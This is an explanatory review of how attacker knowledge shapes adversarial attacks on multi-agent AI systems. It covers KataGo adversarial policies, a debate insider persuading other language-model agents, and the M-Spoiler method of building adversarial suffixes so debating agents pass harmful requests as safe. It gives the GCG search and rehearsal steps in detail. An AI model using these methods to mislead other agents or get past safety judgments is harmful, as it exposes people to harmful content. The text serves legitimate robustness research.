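# How attacker knowledge of other agents' models changes the success of adversarial attacks in multi-agent games

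## What an attacker can know about the agents it faces

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make an AI system fail by controlling its input. In a multi-agent system, where several AI agents share a game or a conversation, an attacker has more options than against a single model. It can play as an opponent, join the group as a member, or give one agent text meant to make it mislead the others. How often these attacks succeed depends partly on what the attacker knows about the models that run the agents. Each model is a neural network whose behaviour is determined by its weights, the numbers adjusted during training.

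Researchers usually describe the setting as a game, which consists of agents, the observations each one receives, the actions open to it (moves on a board, or messages in a discussion) and payoffs that measure how good each outcome is for each agent. An agent's policy assigns a probability to every action it could take next, given what it has observed. If the agents have to give one answer together, the game also needs a rule that combines their separate answers into a group outcome. The attacker tries to make an agent or group fail, and that agent or group is the victim.

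### A board game and a debate

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid or passing, and one player's win is the other's loss. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest Go program publicly available at the time. KataGo's network takes in a position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who is winning, and a search procedure uses both to look ahead. The attacker plays as KataGo's opponent and can change KataGo's input only by placing stones or passing.

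The formal description comes from earlier work on simulated robots. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) had humanoid figures wrestle or try to run past each other. It modelled each contest as a two-player Markov game, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition function that gives the probability of the next state once both players have acted, and a reward function for each player. The victim's policy stays fixed throughout. Gleave and colleagues justify this on the grounds that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. The assumption excludes victims that adapt while under attack.

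*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has four language-model agents debate a multiple-choice exam question. Each agent first answers alone, then reads the others' responses and answers again over three rounds. One of the four is an insider working for the attacker. A majority vote among the other three decides the final answer, so the insider has to persuade two of them to choose its wrong answer. What an agent writes in a given round depends on its context, which consists of the question, its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), and the earlier messages and answers of the agents whose output reaches it. The topology is the pattern of which agents send messages to which.

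An attacker can also influence the agents without joining their conversation. In *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) append an adversarial suffix to the input. The suffix is a string of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) selected by an optimisation procedure for its effect on a model's output. In their main task, the agents debate whether a request is harmful or safe, and the attacker wants them to pass a harmful one as safe. The attack succeeds if a majority of the agents call the request safe, or both when there are only two, so an attacker who fools one agent in a pair still needs that agent to persuade the other.

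### Zero, incomplete and full information

Liu and colleagues sort attackers by how many of the agents' models they know. An attacker with zero information knows none of them. One with incomplete information knows some, typically one, and optimises against the agent running that model, called the target agent. An attacker with full information knows every model. Liu and colleagues equate these levels with the security terms black-box, grey-box and white-box.

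Suppose an attacker builds a suffix on Qwen2, a language model with published weights. The attacker has incomplete information if it targets a debate between Qwen2 and Llama 3, and zero information if the debaters are Llama 3 and Vicuna, since Qwen2 is then only a stand-in model. If the attack still works in the second case, it has transferred, meaning it succeeds on a model other than the one it was built on. Even with zero information about the models, the attacker knows what the agents are debating, and Liu and colleagues use the same system prompts for building a suffix and testing it.

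In this scheme, an attacker knows a model if it holds the model's weights, and the three levels differ only in how many agents' models it knows. The security terms "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" come from work on single systems and describe how much an attacker knows about one system. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has minimal or no knowledge of the system, though it may be able to query the model. Grey-box attackers fall in between, for example knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters. By these definitions, an attacker that can query every agent in a debate but knows little else about them is still a black-box attacker.

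Work on game-playing agents uses "black-box" and "grey-box" in yet other ways. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), a black-box attacker has access to the victim's training environment but not its policy network. Gleave and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker that can sample unlimited actions from a fixed victim but cannot see its weights. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) uses "grey-box" for nearly the same attacker, one that can train against a fixed victim but cannot inspect its weights. Wang and colleagues use "grey-box" for an attacker that can run the victim's network on any position, and "black-box" for transfer to a victim the attacker has never encountered. Adam Gleave co-wrote the last three papers, so rival schools of thought do not explain their different usage.

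Later work has not settled what "black-box" means. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) returns to the term to describe learning against a fixed, deployed victim. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls an earlier attack on cooperating agents "black-box" but notes that the attack needs access to at least one of them.

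The attackers in the robot games and in a language-model debate are therefore both called "black-box" but have little in common. The robot attacker trained for 20 million time steps against the same victim it went on to beat, while the debate attacker had never encountered any of the agents. Counting the agents an attacker knows does not help to describe the Go case either. The Go attacker faces only one opponent and can observe its behaviour exhaustively, but knows none of its weights, so neither "zero" nor "full" information fits.

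"Incomplete information" also has an older meaning in game theory. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, uses it for games whose players lack full information about the rules, such as one another's payoffs or available strategies. He warns against confusing it with imperfect information, which means that a player has not seen some of the previous moves. *A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2022) notes that some authors use the two terms interchangeably. It says that Go has both complete and perfect information, because the rules are explicit and every stone is visible, whereas poker has imperfect information because cards are hidden. An attacker that knows nothing about KataGo's network is therefore still playing a game of complete and perfect information. In a debate, an agent that receives messages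 from only some of the others has imperfect information, however well it knows their models.

The two senses of "incomplete" are related. Harsanyi modeled an unknown feature of a player as a "type" drawn at random. Each player learns only its own type, but everyone knows the probabilities. Ohio State University's lecture notes *Bayesian Games* illustrate this with a rival whose costs may be low or high. An attacker could treat the unknown model behind an agent as that agent's type and weight the candidate models by probability. Liu and colleagues call their problem a game with incomplete information, but their method uses no such distribution. Their attacker practices against a stubborn copy of the one model it has.

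### The separate kinds of knowledge

Because these labels are so loose, it is safer to specify exactly what an attacker has. Weights are the most valuable item because they let the attacker compute gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would change the output. They also give access to internal activations, the intermediate values the network computes before it produces an answer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classes all of these as white-box access and adds a category, "outside-the-box" access, for documentation, code, training data and deployment details. The paper is about auditors, but the category also suits attackers of agent groups. It covers each agent's system prompt and role, the topology, transcripts of past conversations, and the identity of the model behind each agent. If a developer has published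 a model's weights, an attacker who learns the model's name can obtain them.

The last item is permission to query the agents or play against them. An attacker can have any of these items without the others, as the two running cases show. The table compares the KataGo attacker, Ju and colleagues' debate insider, and Liu and colleagues' suffix attacker at the incomplete-information level.

| Kind of knowledge | KataGo attacker | Debate insider | Suffix attacker |
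|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | No | No | Target agent only |
| Internal activations | No | No | Target agent only |
| Model identity | Yes | Not assumed | Target agent only |
| System prompts and roles | None exist | Yes | Prompts fixed between building and testing |
| Topology | Trivial: two players | Yes | Rehearses in a simulated chat |
| Past transcripts | Makes its own by playing | Yes | None |
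| Permission to query or play | Yes, on any position | A limited number of interactions | Only its own copy of the target agent |

The debate insider has read the other agents' instructions and has records of how they respond, so it is far better informed than an attacker who inserts a suffix into a debate between agents it knows nothing about. A count of known models would still score its information as zero. Ju and colleagues treat the system prompts as a separate advantage and run further tests in which they withhold the agents' behavioural profiles or reword the prompts.

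NIST lists query access as a capability of the attacker, separate from its knowledge, but this distinction is hard to maintain when the attacker can learn from the replies. For example, suppose an image classifier returns a score f(x) for an input x. The attacker can raise one pixel by a small amount h, query again, and compute (f(x + h) − f(x)) / h, which approximates the gradient for that pixel. Repeating this for every pixel takes many queries, but it gives an estimate of the full gradient, which an attacker with the weights could compute directly. Text can't be changed by such small amounts, but an attacker can still try whole messages and keep those that work.

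Attackers also differ in how much they learn from each query. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers and found that attacks described as "black-box" made very different assumptions about access. Some attackers could not query the target at all. Others saw only the predicted label, the scores of the top few labels, or every score. Access varies similarly in games. Gleave and colleagues let the attacker see the victim's actions, while Wang and colleagues let it read the probabilities that KataGo's network assigns to all moves.

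Richer feedback does not guarantee a stronger attack in practice. Suya and colleagues adapted existing techniques to the setting where the attacker sees the top few scores. Their attack was the best yet for that setting, but it did worse than established attacks that see only the label. An attacker can always ignore the extra scores, so the worse performance must be due to the methods. Any measured benefit of knowledge therefore also depends on how much effort researchers have put into using it.

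### Attack success rate

Researchers usually measure an attack by its success rate, the share of attempts in which the group ends in the outcome the attacker wanted. In Go, this is the attacker's win rate. Wang and colleagues also report how much computation the attack used, because otherwise training a stronger Go player for longer than KataGo would count as an attack. In a debate, the success rate depends on the attacker's goal. Liu and colleagues call an attack targeted when the group must reach one particular wrong output, and untargeted when any departure from the correct answer will do. The untargeted rate needs a baseline because groups also make mistakes when they aren't attacked. For example, the agents in Ju and colleagues' study answer only 69% of their exam questions correctly without an attack.

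Attack success rates against different groups of agents are not directly comparable, even when the attacker has the same level of knowledge. Liu and colleagues optimised suffixes on Qwen2 and tested them on pairs made up of Qwen2 and one other model. The targeted success rate was 96.5% when the partner was Llama 3, 57.6% with Llama 2 and 7.6% with Vicuna. In every case the attacker had incomplete information, because it knew Qwen2 but not the partner. A researcher who measured success with zero information on one pair and incomplete information on another could easily mistake a difference between partners for an effect of knowledge.

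*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out when two attack success rates can be compared. It treats each rate as an estimate of a probability that depends on the criterion for success, the range of goals the attacker pursues, and the conditions of the attack, including what the attacker knows and how many attempts it gets. The number of attempts alone can outweigh the other factors. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes 98% over 392 attempts. The paper identifies a published comparison in which a method that kept the best of 392 responses scored 89% and a rival allowed a single response scored 31%.

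Errors in judging success can also distort measured success rates. The rules of Go determine the winner, but Liu and colleagues use another language model to read the debate and identify the verdict, with spot checks by hand. If a judge correctly labels a share TPR of true successes and wrongly labels a share FPR of failures as successes, the measured success rate averages TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true rate. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge errs in different directions on the two. Judge errors could also differ between two debates, because groups built from different models write differently.

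Comparisons of attack methods can also be distorted when the attackers have unequal knowledge. Suya and colleagues found papers that claimed a new attack beat older ones, even though the older ones were designed for attackers who knew less. In one case, the claimed advantage disappeared when they gave the older attack stand-in models to work with.

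## What knowing the opponent is worth in theory

Decision theory assumes that the attacker always makes the best use of what it knows, which separates the value of its knowledge from the quality of its methods. The value of a piece of information is then the difference between the attacker's success rate with and without it.

### The value of information

Let θ be the victim's type in Harsanyi's sense, here the model or models behind the agents, and let u(a, θ) be the probability that attack a succeeds against type θ. The attacker knows only how probable each type is, but it may also receive a signal s that is correlated with θ, such as the style of an agent's replies. Its best achievable success rates are:

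- with no signal, V_none = max_a E[u(a, θ)]
- with the signal, V_signal = E_s[max_a E[u(a, θ) | s]]
- with the type known, V_full = E_θ[max_a u(a, θ)]

E is the average over whatever is uncertain. An attacker that knows θ can choose a different attack for each type, while one that doesn't must use the same attack for all types.

These values never decrease as information improves, so V_none ≤ V_signal ≤ V_full. The overall success rate of any attack a is the average, over all signals, of its success rate given each signal. For each signal, the best attack does at least as well as a, so E[u(a, θ)] ≤ V_signal. Choosing a to be the best attack without a signal gives V_none ≤ V_signal. For the second inequality, no attack does better against a type than the best attack for that type. Averaging over the types that remain possible after a signal, and then over signals, gives V_signal ≤ V_full.

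The result holds only if the attacker's probabilities are correct and the victim behaves the same way whether or not the attacker has the information. A victim that notices the attacker has become better informed may change its behaviour and leave the attacker worse off.

Suppose there are two equally likely types of victim and three possible attacks:

| Attack | Success on type A | Success on type B | Average |
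|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Attack 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| General attack | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An attacker that doesn't know the opponent's type does best with the general attack, which succeeds 60% of the time. If it knows the type, it can use the matching specialised attack and succeed 90% of the time. If it follows a signal that names the right type 80% of the time, it succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. That is a gain of 14 percentage points over the general attack, a little under half the 30-point gain from full knowledge.

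Switching from the general attack to a specialised one raises the success rate by 0.3 if the signal is right and lowers it by 0.5 if the signal is wrong. If the signal is right with probability q, following it gives a success rate of 0.1 + 0.8q, which exceeds the general attack's 0.6 only if q is above 0.625. A signal that is right between 50% and 62.5% of the time therefore adds nothing, because the attacker should ignore it and use the general attack. (If the signal were right less than 37.5% of the time, the attacker could beat the general attack by assuming the opposite of what it indicates.) An attacker who confidently believes in the wrong type succeeds only 10% of the time, compared with 60% for one who knows nothing and uses the general attack.

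The value of knowing the opponent's type also depends on how well the general attack works. If that attack succeeded 90% of the time on both types, learning the type would be worthless. An attack that transfers well from a stand-in model is a general attack, so better transfer makes knowledge of the victim less valuable.

In a group, the value of knowing the agents' types also depends on how their answers are combined. For example, an attacker might face two agents, each independently of type A or B, and be able to send each one a separate input with the success rates above. If both agents must fail, the attacker succeeds 36% of the time when it knows neither type, 54% when it knows one and 81% when it knows both, so learning the second type adds more than learning the first. If one failure is enough, the rates are 84%, 96% and 99%, and most of the benefit comes from learning the first type.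 This calculation ignores the influence that agents in a debate have on one another, but it illustrates that theory predicts the ranking of zero, incomplete and full information, not how much the attacker gains from each increase.

### Best responses and exploitability

In a game, the attacker's uncertainty may be about the victim's strategy. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each available action. If the attacker plays x, the victim plays y and the attacker's expected payoff is u(x, y), then the attacker's best response is the strategy that does best against y:

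BR(y) = argmax_x u(x, y)

The adversarial policies that researchers train against frozen Go programs and simulated robots are approximate best responses.

Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium gives the attacker the same expected payoff v, called the value of the game. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, define a strategy's exploitability as how much it loses, relative to the value, against an opponent who best-responds to it. For the victim's strategy y this is:

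ex(y) = max_x u(x, y) − v

An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability. By the minimax theorem, v is both the most the attacker can guarantee itself and the least the victim can hold it to. A victim at equilibrium therefore holds every attacker to v or less, even one that knows the victim's strategy in full. An attacker that knows nothing about the victim can already secure v by playing its own equilibrium strategy, so it gains nothing by learning that the victim is at equilibrium. If the victim plays any other strategy y, the attacker gains at most ex(y) from knowing it.

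Matching pennies is a simple example. Each player shows heads or tails, and the attacker wins 1 if they match and loses 1 if they don't. If the attacker shows heads with probability x and the victim with probability y, the attacker's expected payoff is (2x − 1)(2y − 1). When y = 0.5, this is zero for every x, so the attacker gains nothing from knowing the victim's strategy. But if the victim shows heads 70% of the time, an attacker who always shows heads earns 0.4 per round on average.

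An attacker can know the victim's mixed strategy without being able to foresee its random draws. A model's weights, for example, determine the probabilities of its actions but not which action it will sample. An attacker who also knew the seed of the victim's random number generator could predict each choice and win every round, even at y = 0.5. Go is a turn-based game of perfect information, so an optimal strategy doesn't need randomness, and a perfect player would lose nothing even if its opponent could foresee every move.

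In two-player zero-sum games, then, knowing the victim helps an attacker only where the victim departs from equilibrium. Many game-playing agents learn through self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. Czempin and Gleave explain why self-play may leave weaknesses that an opponent could exploit, even though it should remove them. Self-play converges to an equilibrium if the learning algorithm eventually finds best responses, but in games that resemble rock-paper-scissors it can cycle through strategies without converging. Even in other games, learning can get stuck at a local optimum, or the network may be unable to represent the optimal strategy.

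### More players and other payoffs

The guarantee requires two players with strictly opposed interests. Suppose two drivers are approaching each other and both want to avoid a collision. Both keeping left is one equilibrium and both keeping right is another, so each driver benefits from knowing the other's strategy even if the other plays an equilibrium strategy. An attacker who wants a collision also benefits from knowing it. At equilibrium, no player can raise its own payoff by changing its strategy alone, but this doesn't limit how far one player can lower another's payoff.

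Czempin and Gleave expect victims trained in positive-sum games to be easier to exploit than those trained in zero-sum games, because they may have learned to cooperate in ways an attacker can abuse. Language models in a debate are supposed to take one another's messages into account, so in this respect they are more like the drivers than like Go players.

An attacker facing two teammates can gain by learning how they coordinate, even if payoffs still sum to zero and it already knows how likely each teammate is to choose each action. Suppose all three players choose heads or tails, and the team wins if the teammates match each other but the attacker does not match them. If the teammates choose independently, the most they can guarantee is winning a quarter of the time. If they both follow a private, shared coin flip, they win half the time, but an attacker who can see the coin always beats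 them.

Equilibria are also harder to find in these games. As Li and colleagues note in their survey of adversarial games, computing even an approximate equilibrium is hard with three or more players, or with two players whose payoffs do not sum to zero. A common measure of distance from equilibrium in games with several players is NashConv. It adds up how much each player i could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their strategies:

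NashConv(π) = Σ_i [u_i(BR(π_−i), π_−i) − u_i(π)]

Here π is the full set of strategies and π_−i is that set without player i's strategy. NashConv is zero for two drivers who both keep left, although a saboteur could easily cause a crash. A low NashConv is therefore weak evidence that a cooperating group can withstand an attacker.

### The cost of a wrong model

An attacker usually has only an estimate of the victim's strategy, and a best response to an estimate can fail badly against the real opponent. Johanson and colleagues demonstrated this with programs that play two-player limit Texas hold'em. They recorded each program's play, typically for 5 million hands, and estimated its strategy from how often it took each action in each situation. They then computed a best response to that estimate in a simplified version of the game. They did this for seven programs and played each response against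 all seven.

To make responses less fragile, Johanson and colleagues proposed the restricted Nash response. In a modified game, the opponent must follow the estimated strategy with probability p and can otherwise play anything. The player uses its equilibrium strategy for this modified game. At p = 0 this is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the estimate.

Johanson and colleagues prove that, for any p above zero, no strategy does better than the restricted response against the estimated opponent without being more exploitable. If one did, it would win more in the share p of hands in which the opponent follows the estimate. In the remaining hands, the opponent plays freely and already exploits the restricted response as much as possible, so an alternative that is no more exploitable would do no worse. It would therefore do better in the modified game overall,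 which contradicts the assumption that the restricted response is an equilibrium strategy of that game.

The table shows winnings against four of the programs, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. For comparison, a player who always folds loses 750. A "right" response was computed for the program in that row, and a "wrong" response was computed for any of the other six. Johanson and colleagues set p so that each restricted response had an exploitability of about 100.

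| Opponent | Best response, right | Best response, wrong | Restricted response, right | Restricted response, wrong | Near-equilibrium program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −442 to −20 | 85 | −17 to 38 | 36 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −557 to −48 | 582 | 22 to 72 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −701 to −26 | 293 | −22 to 34 | 41 |
| S1399 | 118 | −305 to 91 | 112 | 12 to 106 | 68 |

A60 is a very weak program, yet all six best responses designed for other opponents lost to it. Small errors about the opponent also reduce winnings. The best response to S1399 won 30% less against S1239 than the best response to S1239 did, although the two programs differ only in how long their equilibrium computation ran. The restricted responses gave up almost three-quarters of the possible winnings against A60 and A80, but they lost little or nothing when the estimate of the opponent was wrong.

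The trade-off is less favourable in other games. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina et al., 2024) analyses it in matching pennies. Suppose a player believes that its opponent always shows heads, and responds by showing heads with probability (1 + λ)/2, where λ measures its trust in this belief. If the belief is right, the player earns λ when it could have earned 1, a shortfall of 1 − λ. If the opponent always shows tails instead, the player earns −λ, a shortfall of 1 + λ. The two shortfalls always add up to 2, so any gain from trusting a correct belief is matched by an equal loss if the belief is wrong. The paper proves that no strategy can improve on this.

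A player can also limit its risk directly by considering only strategies that lose at most ε relative to a safe value, and choosing the one that does best against its estimate of the opponent. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) introduced these ε-safe strategies. According to Johanson and colleagues, computing the best one is infeasible even in games of moderate size, whereas a restricted Nash response requires solving only one modified game.

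Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012), in *Safe opponent exploitation*, address the stricter problem of exploiting an opponent in a repeated game without risking the value of the game in expectation. An earlier conjecture held that this was impossible. As *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) explains, their solution depends on "gifts" from the opponent, and their algorithms keep a running count of them. A gift is a mistake that benefits a player who is playing an equilibrium strategy. The player can then risk what the opponent has already given away. Matching pennies has no gifts, because the equilibrium strategy earns exactly zero against every opponent, so any attempt to exploit the opponent puts the value at risk.

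The agent in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) estimates its opponent's strategy from statistically confirmed deviations and computes a restricted response. It then calculates exactly how much a best-responding opponent could win against that response (its exploitability), and plays it only if this amount is within a fixed budget. The bound on expected losses therefore holds even if the estimate is wrong or the opponent knows the agent's strategy. In Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker, a restricted response had an exploitability of 0.15 chips per hand, compared with 2.04 for tossing a coin between an equilibrium strategy and a best response to the same estimate.

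Li and Huang also tested the agent against a decoy, an opponent that displayed a weakness, waited for the agent to start exploiting it, and then switched to a best response. The agent lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand with the budget and 1.25 without it. But the agent is slow to confirm subtle weaknesses. It needs around 1,000 observations to establish that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of the 10% expected at equilibrium. Of 12 opponents with small, widely spread errors, it began to exploit only one within 800 hands and seven within 5,000.

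How much an attacker needs such protection depends on how much a failed attack would hurt it. A frozen victim, like those of Gleave and colleagues, cannot exploit the attacker in return, so the main danger is preparing for the wrong victim. An attacker that can retry with little penalty may do best with an unprotected best response. Protection is more valuable if the victim adapts, if failed attempts expose the attacker, or if a defender has planted a decoy.

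### Opponents who hide or falsify information

*Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) proves that an uninformed player cannot always catch up by observing its opponent over many rounds if the opponent is also planning ahead. "Knowledge" here means knowledge of the game's payoffs, not of the opponent's model. In the paper's setup, two players repeatedly play a game drawn at random from a known distribution. Each player chooses an algorithm that picks its moves based on its initial information and what it has observed so far. The paper examines equilibria in which neither player could do better in the long run by switching algorithms.

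A player's Stackelberg value is the most it could earn by committing to a strategy in advance if the other player then best-responded. If one player knows the game exactly, there is always an equilibrium in which it earns this value. If the other player starts with even slightly imperfect information, there are games in which no equilibrium lets it earn its own Stackelberg value on average, however many rounds they play.

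The proof uses two games that the less-informed player cannot tell apart because its own payoffs are the same in both. This player would like to respond differently in each game, but the informed player always prefers that it give the response suited to the first. The informed player therefore acts as if they were playing the first game, even when they are playing the second.

In other examples, the less-informed player learns which game it is in but still cannot profit. If its algorithm took advantage of the discovery, the informed player would switch to an algorithm that prevented it. This disadvantage disappears if the player can learn the game from a source its opponent does not control. The lasting advantage also requires one player to be fully informed at the start. If neither is, the less-informed player can do better than its opponent, for example when the payoff from one of its moves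 reveals the game after a single round.

A frozen AI model cannot strategically conceal its behaviour in this way. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues point out that uninformed players did reach the benchmark in earlier studies, but typically against opponents who responded to each round without planning ahead. By analogy, their negative result offers little protection to a fixed victim that an attacker can query at will. Published weights would also count as an outside source of information, since the victim does not control what the attacker learns from them.

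A player can go further and plant false information. McMahan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Inception*, study Markov games in which the attacker deceives the victim about the attacker's own rewards. They illustrate this with a one-step game, shown here with the victim's payoff first and the attacker's second:

| | Attacker plays left | Attacker plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Victim plays up | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
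| Victim plays down | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The attacker never does better by playing right than by playing left. A victim who knows the attacker's payoffs expects left and plays down, which earns the victim 1 and the attacker nothing. But if the attacker convinces the victim that it prefers right, the victim plays up. The attacker then plays left and earns 5, while the victim earns nothing. A victim who ignores the claim can guarantee itself an average of 0.5 by choosing between up and down at random, although the attacker can still average 2.5 by playing left. The victim earns 1 with true information, an average of 0.5 with none and 0 with false information.

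In a longer game, finding the best lie is a difficult optimisation problem. McMahan and colleagues simplify it by considering only false rewards that would make one strategy dominant, meaning it would be the attacker's best choice whatever the victim did. A victim who assumes the attacker is rational will expect that strategy and best-respond to it. The attacker can then work backwards from the last step of the game, testing at each state which action it should pretend to prefer. Computation time grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

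The paper is purely theoretical. Its attacker must know the victim's rewards and how the victim forms its beliefs, and both players must know how actions change the state of the game. The attacker does not, though, need to tamper with the victim's rewards.

The attack exploits a standard assumption in game theory, that each player knows what the others want and that they are rational. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) argues that this kind of assumption is untenable in security, where adversaries tend to conceal information. Its agent instead estimates how likely each of its adversary's possible next moves is, and updates those estimates by observing how the adversary behaves. It therefore relies less on claims about the adversary's rewards, but behaviour can also mislead, as Li and Huang's decoy did.

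## Zero, incomplete and full information compared in language-model debates

Decision theory implies that an attacker with more information can do at least as well as one with less, but only experiments can measure the difference. Liu and colleagues (EMNLP 2025) attacked groups of language models with zero, incomplete and full information, and concluded that success improves as the attacker's information increases. Their tables support the narrower claim that the improvement depends on which agent the attacker learns about. In each of the three pairs of agents that allow a direct comparison, learning about one agent raised the success rate by 50 to 69 percentage points, while learning about the other raised it by less than 5.

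### How the attack works

An attacker usually builds an adversarial suffix by choosing the answer they want and searching for tokens that make the model likely to give it. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives that answer after reading the request and the suffix, so a lower loss means a more effective suffix. Liu and colleagues use GCG, a standard search method of this kind, as their baseline. GCG starts from a string of placeholder characters, uses the model's gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, and keeps the version with the lowest loss. An attacker who knew every agent in a group could minimise the sum of the agents' losses, but one with incomplete information can compute only the target agent's loss.

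A suffix built on one model alone only has to produce the first answer the attacker wants. In a debate, the target agent then reads its partner's objections and may change its answer. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the target agent first classifies a request for identity theft instructions as safe, then switches to "harmful" after its partner disagrees.

Their own attack, M-Spoiler, rehearses this argument while it builds the suffix. The attacker has no access to the partner, so copies of the target agent fill the other roles:

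1. The target agent reads the request with the current suffix and gives a verdict.
2. A second copy, the stubborn agent, replies several times. The attacker instructs it to insist that the request is harmful, whatever the target agent thinks.
3. A third copy, the critical agent, picks out the most stubborn reply and passes it to the target agent.
4. The target agent gives its verdict again.
5. The attacker combines the target agent's losses from every turn and adjusts the suffix to reduce the total.

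This cycle runs up to 500 times. The combined loss is a weighted average over the N turns of the rehearsal:

L = Σ_k α^(k−1) L_k / Σ_k α^(k−1), for k = 1 to N

L_k is the target agent's loss in turn k, and a value of α below 1 gives more weight to early turns. Liu and colleagues chose this weighting because they expect a target agent that starts with the correct verdict to be hard to sway later. With their settings of α = 0.6 and two turns, the first turn gets 62.5% of the weight and the second gets 37.5%. The gradients used to shortlist tokens are averaged with equal weights.

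The stubborn agent is a deliberately difficult partner, and the attacker does not try to predict how the real partner will respond. An attacker with transcripts of the real partner could train a model to imitate it, as Ju and colleagues do for their debate insider.

### Results at the three levels

Liu and colleagues ran most of their experiments on six models with published weights and 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna, Qwen2, Mistral and Guanaco. All six date from 2023 or 2024 and are far weaker than current models. The agents debated whether 48 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful prompts, were harmful or safe. Each experiment ran every request with three random seeds, for a total of 144 attempts, so a rate of 4.16% means six successes.

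A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 judged the outcomes. Its task was easy because the agents had to state their verdict at the start of every reply, so judging errors are unlikely to explain differences of 50 points.

The table shows M-Spoiler's success rate at each level, with the baseline in brackets. At the zero and incomplete levels, the attacker built its suffixes on Qwen2.

| Attacker's information | First pair tested | Second pair tested |
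|---|---|---|
| Zero | Llama 3 and Vicuna: 4.16% (0%) | Llama 3 and Guanaco: 6.25% (0%) |
| Incomplete | Qwen2 and Llama 3: 96.52% (72.91%) | Qwen2 and Llama 2: 57.63% (25.69%) |
| Full | Qwen2 and Qwen2: 98.61% (95.83%) | Qwen2 and Llama 2: 62.24% (27.27%) |

No pair of models appears at all three levels of information, and only Qwen2 with Llama 2 appears at two, so differences between the rows may partly reflect the models being compared. With that limitation, the results suggest that knowing one agent makes an enormous difference and that knowing the second adds a little more.

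Even the zero-information rates are hard to interpret, because some groups accept harmful requests without any attack. Liu and colleagues do not give an unattacked rate for either zero-information pair. For Qwen2 paired with Guanaco, they report an unattacked rate of 2.5% in one table and 9.2% in another. The 6.25% success rate against Llama 3 and Guanaco may therefore include some requests the pair would have accepted without an attack, although the baseline suffixes had a success rate of zero against the same pair.

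### Easy and difficult partners

The choice of pairs matters because some models are much easier to persuade than others. Liu and colleagues tested M-Spoiler with each of the six models as the target agent and each as its partner. The next table averages the results for each model over its pairings with the other five.

| Model | Average success when the attacker knows this model | Average success when this model is the unknown partner |
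|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 16.7% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3 | 15.5% | 75.2% |
| Vicuna | 33.5% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2 | 39.4% | 33.0% |
| Mistral | 55.6% | 18.4% |
| Guanaco | 45.5% | 14.0% |

The average ranges from 10% to 75% depending on the partner. Vicuna and Guanaco are the most difficult partners, and each appears in one of the zero-information pairs. Llama 3 and Llama 2 are the easiest, and they appear in the incomplete-information pairs. The comparison therefore tests zero information on more difficult groups than incomplete information.

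With different examples, the apparent gain from knowing one agent would have been 3 to 9 percentage points instead of 51 to 92. An attacker who knew Qwen2 succeeded 7.6% of the time against Qwen2 and Vicuna, while an attacker with zero information succeeded 4.2% of the time against Llama 3 and Vicuna. When Guanaco replaced Vicuna in both pairs, the rates were 15.3% and 6.3%.

The partner model's size seems to matter less than its family. When Liu and colleagues paired Qwen2 with Llama 2, the attack success rate was 57.6% with the 7-billion-parameter version, 51.4% with the 13-billion version and 60.4% with the 70-billion version. With Llama 3, it was 96.5% for the small version and 89.6% for the 70-billion version.

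### The step from incomplete to full information

A debate between two Qwen2 agents counts as full information only because both agents run the same model. The attacker builds a suffix on Qwen2 exactly as it does at the incomplete level, but here the second agent is also Qwen2. If the attacker did not know which model the second agent ran, it would use the same suffix and succeed just as often.

Identical models also tend to agree. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change? (2026)* instructed debating models to take a hostile tone and recorded their replies to one another. Members of mixed-family committees leaned towards disagreement in 39% to 44% of replies, compared with 8% to 12% when all members shared a model. A high success rate against two Qwen2 agents may therefore reflect how readily they agree, as well as the attacker's knowledge of both. In Liu and colleagues' experiments,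 attacks on same-model pairs succeeded 80% to 100% of the time, with an average of 94%.

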